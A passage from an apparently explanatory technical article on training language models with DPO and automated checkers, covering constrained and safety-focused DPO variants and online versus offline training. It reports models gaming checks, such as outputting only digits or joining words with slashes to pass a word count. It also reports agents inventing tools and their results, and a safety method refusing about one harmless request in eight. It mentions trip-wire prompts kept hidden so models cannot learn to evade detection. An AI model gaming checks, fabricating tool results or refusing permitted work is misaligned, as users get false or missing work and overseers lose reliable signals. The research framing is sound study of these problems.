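No check fully covers an ordinary writing task, so Yoon and colleagues used a language model to judge quality. They trained five model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with a reward equal to the share of constraints met. On average, the share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the judge's quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Both changes were largest for constraints on individual words.

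That loss of quality could come from meeting awkward constraints, or from neglecting the request itself, which the reward didn't measure. Yoon and colleagues' breakdown helps to separate the two explanations. Quality fell by 2.05 points where the original model had failed the check and the trained one passed, but it also fell by 1.26 points where both had passed. In the second group, the original model had already met the constraint with a better answer, so the constraint can't have forced the drop. Rating answers only against the request can penalise those that meet a constraint, but that bias should largely cancel when both answers meet it.

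A constraint can also lower response quality without any further training by the researchers. Yoon and colleagues gave current commercial and open models the same requests with and without a constraint, and quality was lower with the constraint for every model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality without a constraint. When asked to include exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but scored 2.00.

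Both studies show that exact checks can mislead training, but they used reinforcement learning, so they don't measure how serious the problem is under DPO. The loss is also not inevitable, since general abilities held up in *VerIF*, which combined code checks with model checks.

The reply holds when a program can check the whole aim, as in Arunkumar and colleagues' task. Even then, good results on the training prompts don't show how well the policy will do on other prompts.

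### Why the training log can't settle it

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot, in general, tell from the records of a training run whether a checker is passing wrong outputs. Two worlds could have the same checker and the same outputs, with every passing output correct in one world and some wrong in the other. Training uses only the checker's results, so it produces the same records in both worlds, and an alarm based on those records would go off equally often in each.

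The proof is about reinforcement learning, but DPO pairs that depend only on a checker's results have the same limitation. The proof assumes that the records contain no other information about correctness, so the limitation doesn't apply to a person who reads the outputs.

The pass rate can rise while the share of summaries that both pass and are accurate falls. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, but the share of passing summaries with a factual error rises from 20% to 60%. Summaries that both pass and are accurate then fall from 40% of the total to 32%. Moya and colleagues also point out that this can reinforce itself, because the more often faulty outputs pass, the more of the reward signal comes from them. Repeated rounds of DPO carry the same risk if each round takes its chosen outputs from the latest policy's passes.

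### A test that separates the causes

The editor can find out what a higher pass rate means by adding five measurements, all on articles that she kept out of training:

| Measurement | How to apply it to the summaries | What a poor result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second measure | A person compares passing summaries with the articles | Factual errors point to an omission; summaries over the limit point to a checker error |
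| Held-out constraints | Ask for 30 or 120 words, reword the request, or limit sentence length | The policy has fitted the training template |
| Quality with the constraint removed | Compare the models before and after training, with and without the limit | A cost of the limit, neglect of the request or general damage |
| Diversity | Sample 16 summaries per article at a fixed temperature and compare them | The policy has collapsed onto one formula |
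| Several checkpoints | Repeat the other measurements after 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, and record the KL divergence | The point at which quality starts to fall |

The second measure must be independent of whatever ranked the pairs. Reading 100 passing summaries takes an afternoon and can reveal omissions and checker errors. If none of the 100 contains an error, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. A language model can read more summaries, but the editor should first test the model on summaries with known mistakes, such as swapped names.

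She can also test the checker before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each check preferred the worse of two, counting a tie as half. The sufficiency check did so 21% of the time. This rate is especially useful for DPO because every strict preference for the worse output would become a reversed training pair.

Removing the constraint calls for four numbers. Suppose judges rate the summaries out of 10, and the right-hand column includes only summaries that pass:

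| | Without the 50-word limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| After training | 7.9 | 5.0 |

Before training, the limit lowered summary quality by one point, which the editor may have to accept. After training, it lowers quality by 2.9 points, so training has added a loss that the limit itself doesn't require. If the left-hand column had also dropped to 5.0, training would have made the model's summaries worse in general. The summaries in each cell should cover the same articles, since the untrained model may pass only on the easy ones.

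Guo and colleagues add prompts, called trip wires, designed to elicit known shortcuts such as copying a placeholder, repeating a word to reach a count or filling a list with dummy entries. They keep these prompts out of the reward because a model trained on them could learn to avoid detection. Similarly, if the editor uses the second measure to choose the best of four checkpoints, that measure becomes a target too, and she needs a fresh set of articles to find out how good the chosen checkpoint is.

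## Can constraints be met without losing quality?

DPO with two signals, one for quality and one for violations, has greatly reduced rule-breaking in several experiments. In most of them the model also became less useful, though often by less than with rival methods. Two signals are necessary because a checker's pass rate can rise while qualities it doesn't measure get worse.

### Putting a price on violations

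The usual approach is to maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit d. A standard way to solve this problem is to build the limit into the objective, which gives the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big)$$

The *multiplier* λ is the price of a violation, in units of reward. For a fixed λ, the best policy is the one from the DPO derivation with r − λc in place of r. After finding that policy, the algorithm measures its average cost and adjusts the price:

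$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it.

Suppose the newspaper editor's model can write only two summaries of the hospital article. The first has 60 words, a reward of 1 for completeness and a cost of 1 for breaking the 50-word limit. The second has 45 words and scores 0 on both. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5. The editor has time to shorten one summary in five by hand, so d is 0.2. With η = 2 and a starting price of 0, the multiplier develops as follows:

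| | λ | Share of overlong summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 88% |
| After 1 update | 1.36 | 33% |
| After 2 updates | 1.62 | 23% |
| After 4 updates | 1.68 | 20% |
| Fixed price, too low | 1 | 50% |
| Fixed price, too high | 5 | 0.03% |

A fixed multiplier of 5 is too high because it almost eliminates the more complete summary, which the editor could have accepted one time in five. If the adjusted multiplier had started at 5, ten updates would have brought it down to about 1.8. A fixed multiplier of 1.69 would also work, but the right value depends on the rewards, the reference probabilities and β, so a developer seldom knows it in advance. The mixed reward for instruction following used fixed weights of this kind.

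### Constrained DPO

DPO needs rankings, but the Lagrangian produces a score, r − λc. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the score back into rankings. Their method, C-DPO, requires a trained reward model for helpfulness and a trained cost model for harm. Each round has four steps:

1. Score both outputs in every pair with r − λc.
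2. Draw a new label for the pair at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability for the two scores.
3. Train a policy on the new labels with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. Estimate the policy's average cost and update λ.

At the end, the algorithm keeps the policy with the highest reward among those that met the limit.

The random draw in the second step makes the 20% target reachable. At λ = 1.69, the longer summary scores −0.69 and the shorter one scores 0, so the shorter one becomes the chosen output two times in three, and DPO's optimum is the desired 20% overlong summaries. If the higher-scoring summary were always chosen, as it would be with a deterministic checker, the longer summary would be chosen every time at any λ below 1 and never at any λ above it. DPO's optimum would then jump from 100% overlong summaries to none, and no value of λ would give 20%.

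Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset that records which answer is more helpful, which is safer and whether each is safe. They then sampled five answers to each of 2,000 test prompts and scored them with learned models. The limit on average cost was 0:

| Training | Average reward | Average cost and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.78 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
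| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (PPO with a cost limit) | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

At λ = 0.4, C-DPO met the limit and achieved a higher reward than the other two models that met it. Its reward was still about 30% lower than DPO's without a limit.

What Liu and colleagues call a safety guarantee limits only the average cost, so a very safe answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of the answers have a cost above 0 at λ = 0.4, and about 22% do at λ = 1. A developer who cares about individual answers may therefore have to push the average well below the limit.

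### Primal-dual DPO

C-DPO involves three trained models, for reward, cost and the policy itself. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, manage with two. They first train a helpful model, π_h, with ordinary DPO on helpfulness rankings. Its implicit reward then replaces the reward model. The second stage trains the policy on pairs ranked by safety. Write y_s for the safer output and y_u for the less safe one. After the reference model's terms cancel, the loss is

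$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_h(y_s \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_h(y_u \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ in place of β. A larger λ therefore lets the policy move further from the helpful model to become safer. In the two-summary example, the first stage would give the overlong summary a probability of 0.88, and the second, with λ = 1.69, would reduce it to 0.20.

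To update λ, the algorithm samples outputs from the current policy, asks several people whether each one is safe and estimates the average cost from their answers. Du and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the excess cost both approach zero with enough rounds, enough labels and preference data that cover the relevant outputs. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Both kinds of ranking follow the Bradley-Terry model, with bounded rewards and costs.
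- Some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, and the developer knows an upper bound for the multiplier.
- The policy can represent the distributions that the theory calls for.

A checker that always ranks the same output higher violates the first assumption, and λ then no longer determines where the policy ends up, just as β doesn't in ordinary DPO. The error bound also grows with the number of possible prompt-output pairs, which makes it far too large to be useful for real text. The guarantee covers a policy picked at random from all the rounds, not specifically the last one.

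The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate rankings for helpfulness and safety. Collecting human labels during training was too expensive, so one version kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another adjusted λ for 20 steps using a public cost model, which brings back the third model. In that version, λ rose while the cost was too high and then fell, as intended.

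Du and colleagues report better results than all rival methods on the TruthfulQA test set, but Beaver-v3, a PPO model trained with separate reward and cost models, did better on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. The evidence for adjusting the multiplier is less clear. Du and colleagues say that the adjustment greatly improved results, but in one of their tables the adjusted version has an average reward of −9.96 and an average cost of 3.05 at the default limit. In another, the fixed version with λ = 3 has a reward of 0.14 and a cost of −10.60, which is better on both counts. The same two models scored both versions.

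The adjusted version was also sensitive to the limit. Relaxing it from 1.495 to 1.5 raised the reward from −9.96 to −4.26. With a limit of 1.6, the average test cost was 5.63. Training and testing used different cost models, which may have different scales, so meeting the limit on one doesn't guarantee meeting it on the other.

### SafeDPO

A limit on the average is unsuitable when a single violation does serious harm. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead requires every output to be safe. It gives unsafe outputs a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal policy never produces them and keeps the safe outputs in the same relative proportions as the KL-penalised objective would.

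The method needs one helpfulness ranking per pair and a yes-or-no safety label for each output. It has a single training stage, with no reward model, cost model or multiplier. Before training, it edits the pairs:

| Preferred output | Other output | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Stays the same |
| Unsafe | Safe | The labels switch |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Dropped |

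A pass-or-fail checker could supply SafeDPO's safety labels. If the editor ranked the four hospital summaries by usefulness, she would prefer the accurate 53-word summary to the nine-word one that contains almost no information. SafeDPO would reverse that pair because the longer summary exceeds the word limit. The accurate 46-word summary and the version with swapped names both pass the check, so SafeDPO would keep her preference for the accurate one. Pairs ranked by the checker alone would not include that comparison, because the checker cannot rank two valid outputs.

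The loss adds a margin Δ to pairs of a safe and an unsafe output:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h - (u_r - u_c)\,\Delta\big)$$

Here h is the log-ratio gap, and u_c and u_r are 1 if the chosen or rejected output is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the optimum. The optimum already requires an infinite gap between safe and unsafe outputs, so a finite margin only changes how hard training pushes towards that gap. In practice, a margin of 50 made the model less helpful. The theory also assumes that the reference model gives safe outputs some minimum probability for every prompt, which a refusal can normally satisfy.

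A trained network doesn't reach the ideal of zero unsafe outputs. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, a cost model classified about 97% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers as safe, and the share was between 95.5% and 97.9% for models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Only removing pairs with an unsafe chosen output, without reversing any, left the answers much less safe, so the reversed pairs matter.

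The cost in helpfulness depends on who measures it. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO's answers as the most helpful of all the methods. Five human annotators, who judged two answers to each of 100 test questions, disagreed:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF (PPO with a cost limit) | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gives safer answers credit for helpfulness. The human scores may exaggerate the loss, since many of the questions ask for something harmful and a good refusal can look unhelpful. A cleaner test is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts, some of which resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. It also has 200 unsafe prompts:

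| Training | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Safe answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without unsafe chosen outputs | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO for safety | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers, but it refused about one harmless request in eight. A model with no failures on 200 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

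Du and colleagues found that SafeDPO performed worse than their own method. However, they ran it without the supervised fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues did before SafeDPO, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

### Controllers for simulated robots

The same problem arises when a developer wants to make a machine's control policy safer without retraining it from scratch. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) adapts DPO to continuous control, where the policy repeatedly observes a state and chooses numerical actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. It uses 100 recordings of safe, high-reward behaviour and 20 of unsafe behaviour.

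DPO needs two actions for the same state, but a recording contains only one. PREFINE therefore samples the second from the current policy. In a safe recording, the recorded action a⁺ is the chosen one and the sampled action a′ is rejected. In an unsafe recording, the sampled action is chosen and the recorded action a⁻ is rejected. With h(a, b) for the log-ratio gap between a chosen action a and a rejected action b, the loss is

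$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h(a^+, a')) + \kappa \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h(a', a^-))\big]$$

where s is the state. The term with weight κ is ordinary supervised training on the safe actions, and it anchors the policy to behaviour that earns reward. Without it, the cost fell further but the reward collapsed early in training.

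Nobody checks the sampled actions, so the labels are noisy. An unsafe recording can contain many harmless actions, and the sampled action may be no safer than the recorded one. Verma and colleagues found that the share of comparisons in which the safety labels contradicted each other fell during training from about 70% to 62% on one task and from 54% to 38% on another.

They report that PREFINE reduces violations and catastrophic failures by more than 60% while keeping the original reward behaviour. Their results on 12 simulated tasks support the first claim better than the second. In the table, a normalised cost below 1 counts as safe, and the last row averages the published scores:

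| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.13 |
| HopperVelocity | 0.93 | 0.66 | 8.24 | 0.33 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 0.41 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.23 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 0.87 | 0.65 | 5.65 | 0.36 |

PREFINE cut average cost by 94%, but average reward fell by a quarter. Reward stayed the same on only one task, AntVelocity, and CarCircle remained over the cost limit. Some loss of reward may be unavoidable, because the fastest way to move may be unsafe. PREFINE kept more reward than the alternatives. Imitating the safe recordings gave an average reward of 0.57 and left six of the 12 tasks over the limit. PREFINE took about 1.5 hours to train on one task, compared with more than 10 for two established methods.

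### Signals that disagree about a pair

Two signals can rank the same pair in opposite orders. SafeDPO gives safety priority and reverses the pair, but neither signal always deserves priority. Meng, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in video generation in *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (2026). For a prompt about a slice of lemon sinking in water, one clip had more realistic sinking and bubbles but showed a whole lemon instead of a slice. A judge of physics prefers that clip, although it fits the prompt worse.

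Meng and colleagues generated two clips for each of 10,000 captions with Wan, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. A vision-language model, helped by measurements of motion and depth, chose the physically better clip. Its choices agreed with people's on 75.5% of 1,000 pairs. A second model, ViCLIP, scored how well each clip matched its caption. In 51.5% of pairs, the physically better clip had the lower caption score. Two unrelated signals would disagree on about 50% of pairs, so the main problem seems to be that the physical ranking gives almost no information about how well a clip matches its caption. Meng and colleagues instead describe the disagreement as a systematic conflict.

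Their method, physical and semantic DPO (PSDPO), multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight. With ΔS for the chosen clip's caption score minus the rejected clip's, the weight is

$$W(\Delta S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta S \ge 0 \\ e^{\Delta S/\tau} & \text{if } \Delta S < 0 \end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.02, a pair with ΔS = −0.01 keeps 61% of its weight, while a pair with ΔS = −0.10 keeps less than 1%. The model therefore still learns about physics from pairs with mild conflicts. Training uses only the agreeing pairs for the first 1,000 steps and all pairs for the remaining 2,000. Like the energy weights in Physio-DPO, these weights change only how fast the policy learns from each pair.

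VBench measures general video quality and fit to the prompt, and VideoPhy-2 rates physical realism on a five-point scale:

| Training | VBench total | VBench fit to prompt | VideoPhy-2 physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.31 | 76.65 | 3.675 |
| Supervised | 83.10 | 77.51 | 3.743 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 82.79 | 77.01 | 3.755 |
| Supervised, then PSDPO in one stage | 83.69 | 77.08 | 3.766 |
| Supervised, then PSDPO in two stages | 84.13 | 78.25 | 3.775 |

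Two-stage PSDPO has the best score in every column, so here improving on the second signal didn't require doing worse on the first. Meng and colleagues also report that the score on VideoPhy-2's hardest prompts doubled, although only from 0.039 to 0.078.

The improvements may be partly chance. A larger τ brings PSDPO closer to ordinary DPO, so at τ = 0.10 its fit to the prompt should be near the one-stage and DPO scores of 77.08 and 77.01, but it was 73.61. That gap is larger than any of the gains in the table, so if it reflects normal variation between runs, the gains could too. The weights alone made almost no difference to the fit, which improved mainly when the researchers added the two stages.

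### Fewer invented tool calls, at a price

An AI agent can call external tools, such as a calculator or a weather service. If the right tool is missing, the agent should say so, but some models invent a tool and its result. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Reasoning Trap*, using 296 tools and requests that nobody could answer without the matching tool. They gave agents either no tools or one irrelevant tool, and a language model judged the answers.

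A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before calling tools got better at its tasks but became much more likely to invent or misuse tools. Yin and colleagues then tried to fix this by training the model further with DPO. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen answer said so and the rejected one invented a tool. To keep the model from becoming too cautious, they added pairs in which the tool was available, with a chosen answer that called it correctly and a rejected one that refused to help.

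| Model | Invented or misused tools, none available | Invented or misused tools, one irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With an instruction not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reversed a little over 60% of the increase in invented and misused tools, but removed almost half of the gain in task reward. This one result is too little evidence for Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably reduces usefulness, since a different β, an anchor like PREFINE's or another mix of preference pairs might have kept more of the reward.

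The pairs meant to preserve usefulness compare a correct call only with a refusal. They train the agent to use a tool when one is available, but not to choose the right call over a wrong one. The task reward also depends on choosing the right call, and neither type of pair protects that skill. The obvious next experiment would be to add pairs that rank a successful call above a failed one.

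## When is online reinforcement learning or output filtering better?

Online training usually beats DPO on a fixed dataset when the checker is fast enough to test new outputs throughout training. If no violation may reach the user, a developer needs to filter outputs or restrict what the model can generate, because training makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out.

### Four uses of the same checker

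The newspaper editor's word counter can rank summaries for a DPO dataset or score new summaries during reinforcement learning. It can also reject summaries that are too long before the editor sees them, or block any token that would take a summary over the limit.

| Use | Checker calls | With a slow checker | Passes and failures needed | Guarantee for a delivered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | One per sampled output, before training | Works, because checks can run in parallel | At least one of each per prompt | None |
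| Reinforcement learning | One per new output, throughout training | Every step waits for results | Outputs with different scores for the same prompt | None |
| Filtering | One per attempt, for as long as the model is in use | The user waits | One pass | It passed the check |
| Restricted generation | One or more per token | Impractical | Neither | It obeys the rule |

If a share p of a model's summaries pass, a filter needs 1/p attempts on average. That is 2.5 attempts at a pass rate of 40% and 50 attempts at 2%. A system that stops after 16 attempts would return nothing for 72% of requests with a 2% pass rate. The editor never receives a summary that fails the check, but she may not receive a summary at all. The filter also catches only what the program tests, so a summary with the two names swapped still gets through.

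Filtering leaves the policy unchanged, so it can't teach the model to join words with slashes to fool the word counter. It also keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions. If a fraction p of outputs pass, the KL divergence between the filtered outputs and the model's ordinary ones is −ln p, or 0.92 at a pass rate of 40%. This is the smallest divergence possible for any distribution that always passes.

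Restricted generation can produce summaries that obey the limit but read badly. Suppose a model opens 90% of its summaries with "The" and 10% with "Okafor", and that 1% of the first group and 90% of the second stay within the limit. After filtering, 91% of the remaining summaries open with "Okafor". With token blocking, the model still opens with "The" 90% of the time, because that word doesn't break any rule by itself. It then has to finish those summaries with an ending that it would normally choose only 1% of the time.

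Blocking tokens also requires a rule that a program can apply to unfinished text. A program can check a word limit or a programming language's syntax this way, but a physics simulator needs a complete object to test.

### What the checks cost

Suppose a developer creates DPO training data by sampling 8 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and checking each output once. That takes 80,000 checks. Reinforcement learning that runs for 2,000 steps and checks 512 outputs per step takes 1,024,000 checks, almost 13 times as many.

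| Checker | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds, one copy | 13 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| One minute, one copy | 56 days | Almost 2 years |
| One minute, 512 copies | 2.6 hours | 33 hours |
| One minute, unlimited copies | 1 minute | 33 hours |

With the fast checker, the difference hardly matters because generating a million outputs will probably take longer than checking them. With the slow one, extra computers speed up reinforcement learning only up to a point. Each step needs outputs from the policy that the previous step produced, so 2,000 steps mean waiting at least 2,000 minutes. The checks for DPO don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. The researchers who trained a generator of stable 3D objects ran their simulations in advance for this reason.

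The compute a filter needs depends on how many people use the model. If DPO raises the pass rate from 40% to 95%, as in the earlier example, the filter needs an average of 1.05 attempts per delivered summary instead of 2.5. After about 55,000 requests, the number of attempts saved matches the 80,000 checks used in training. A developer who needs a filter anyway may therefore still save money by training first.

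### Why a fixed dataset goes stale

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that a policy in training may eventually write text that looks nothing like the outputs in a fixed dataset, and the DPO loss then has little bearing on what it writes. Suppose most of the editor's pairs compare an 80-word summary with a 45-word one. Once the policy writes 45-word summaries, its most common mistake might be failing to mention Daniel Reyes, and the dataset may contain few pairs that correct this.

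*Iterative DPO* trains on the whole dataset, uses the resulting policy to generate a new dataset, and repeats. *Online DPO* generates new pairs at every step. The current policy generates several outputs per prompt, a reward model or checker scores them, and the best and worst become the next pair. This keeps the simple DPO loss, but the outputs can no longer all be checked before training starts.

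*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places online and offline DPO on a single scale, s, which is the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the outputs. Online DPO has s = 1. DPO on a fixed dataset never refreshes that model, so s is infinite. Values in between are "semi-online".

A semi-online method suits slow checkers better than a fully online one. In the cost example, refreshing the generator every 100 steps would group the same number of checks into 20 batches of 51,200. With enough copies of the one-minute checker to run each batch in parallel, the waiting time would fall from 33 hours to 20 minutes.

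### How much do fresh outputs help?

Early evidence favoured online methods. Lanchantin et al. cite 2024 studies by Xu et al. and Chen et al. which found that DPO performed worse than methods such as PPO, as well as several studies in which repeated rounds of DPO beat a single round. Those comparisons did not show whether the advantage came from the algorithm or from the fresh outputs.

Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two by running DPO with different values of s and comparing it with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a program that compared each final answer with the known one. In separate runs, they trained it on ordinary chat requests with a reward model. The first two score columns show the share of mathematics problems solved, and the last shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

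| Training | Generator refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | – |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

Fresh outputs account for most of the advantage, since online DPO did about as well as GRPO. On mathematics, outputs up to 100 updates old were fresh enough. For chat, the researchers report results only for shorter intervals, because 100 updates was too unstable with their chat settings and 32 already covered the whole training set. The standard errors on Math500, between 1.1 and 1.6 points, come from sampling each trained model repeatedly, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

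Stale outputs may also explain part of GRPO's lead over DPO on IFBench and BlocksWorld, where DPO learned from fixed pairs.

DPO normally uses one correct and one incorrect answer per problem. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one didn't substantially improve the results here. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers, which researchers often do to counter likelihood displacement, didn't either. Lanchantin and colleagues say this loss didn't help because the chosen answers' log-probabilities hardly fell in these runs.

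Online training also had drawbacks. In the mathematics runs, the policy's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated, which leaves less variety in the sampled answers to learn from. About half the problems in each batch also produced no preference pair, because the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect.

Results were more mixed for a smaller model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, using the same code and training data for each method as far as possible. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of the test problems and DPO solved 49.1%. DPO was a weak baseline, since supervised training on the reference solutions reached 54.4%. On the harder MATH benchmark, GRPO and DPO scored practically the same, at 26.6% and 26.5%.

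That tie is consistent with the gap on Math500, which also consists of competition problems, because Li trained only on easier problems while Lanchantin and colleagues trained on competition mathematics. Together, the two studies suggest that fresh outputs mainly help with the kind of task used in training.

At 0.5 billion parameters, the GRPO version scored 32.5%, slightly below DPO's 34.0%, and cost 46 times as much as the best methods that use fixed data. Li attributes GRPO's success at the larger size to the model's ability to produce enough correct solutions to learn from. Li didn't run online training at 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the ranking of the other methods changed between those sizes, so the 9-point lead may not hold for larger models.

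Li also compared 20 versions of DPO, using five random seeds for each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons, although ORPO averaged 4.1 points higher. With so few seeds, a real gain of that size could fail to reach significance. One version labelled "online DPO" scored 48.4%, against 49.8% for ordinary DPO, but it probably didn't sample new outputs, because Li groups it with the methods that use pairs collected in advance.

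Online training can have an advantage in theory. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a policy with one adjustable parameter between −4 and 4. DPO on fixed data settles between 0 and 2 and does as well as RLHF, while online DPO moves to 4 and earns a higher true reward. This shows that fresh samples can change the solution as well as the speed of training, though only in an example built for the purpose.

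### What repeated sampling does to the policy

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out how the choice of sampled outputs affects the result. They mainly study IPO, the loss with a finite target, because its best policy has an exact formula. Let P_ij be the probability that the judge prefers output i to output j, and let μ_j be the probability of sampling output j for a comparison. In the notation used earlier, the best policy is

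$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}\Big)$$

The sum is output i's average win rate against the sampled outputs, so the result depends on which rivals it meets.

Take three summaries that meet three, two and one of the editor's constraints, and a checker that always prefers the one that meets more. With τ = 0.1, training increases the odds of the best summary over the second-best by these factors:

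| Share of samples: best, second, worst | Increase in odds, best over second |
|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 2.7 times |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 28 times |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 90 times |

A policy that already writes good summaries will sample them more often, and Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the preferences, training on those samples favours the best one more strongly. The ranking stays correct for any sampling distribution if preferences are stronger between outputs further apart in the order, as in the usual Bradley-Terry model. Without such structure, no fixed sampling distribution can guarantee the highest probability to an output that wins most comparisons against each rival.

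The same effect can build up over repeated rounds. Chen and colleagues let α be the weight of the latest policy in the next round's reference model, with the original reference model making up the rest. In the two-output example, the valid output starts at a probability of 0.20. With τ = 0.5, its probability develops as follows:

| Rounds | Original reference (α = 0) | Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | Latest policy (α = 1) |
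|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.9998 |

IPO's finite target therefore limits the gap only within a round. Further growth may be harmless when it separates valid summaries from invalid ones, because a pass-or-fail checker gives all valid summaries the same score. If the score ranks all outputs without ties, the policy eventually produces only the top one. The crystal generator's reference model also changed every round, and its outputs lost variety until its developers raised the sampling temperature.

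Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A single numerical score can't produce one, but a judge that applies different criteria to different pairs can. Let each output in a three-way cycle beat the next with probability ½ + a, and let λ be the share of samples that come from the latest policy. The policy then keeps oscillating when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1$$

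The process is unstable when τ is below about 0.17, assuming that each output beats the next 80% of the time, the original reference model stays in place and all samples are new. A larger τ, more old samples or a stronger tie to the original reference model makes it stable.

Chen and colleagues report the same kinds of behaviour for DPO. They tested the formulas on preferences derived from human ratings of four responses per prompt. They compared each pair on a randomly chosen criterion, which gave 118 sets with cyclic preferences and 4,924 with a consistent order. Both oscillation and collapse appeared as predicted. They applied the formula up to 3,000 times in these tests and didn't train a language model.

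The theory favours a stable reference model, but when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed during online DPO on mathematics, the answers became extremely short and the validation reward fell. They suspect the cause was a mixture of very short and very long answers in the samples. The formula treats each answer separately, so it leaves out how a network can learn to write shorter answers from many pairs at once.

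### Judges inside online training

A checker can supply constraints during online training while a reward model scores quality. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, call their version Constrained Generative Policy Optimisation (CGPO). It solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{all constraints met}) = 1,\;\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

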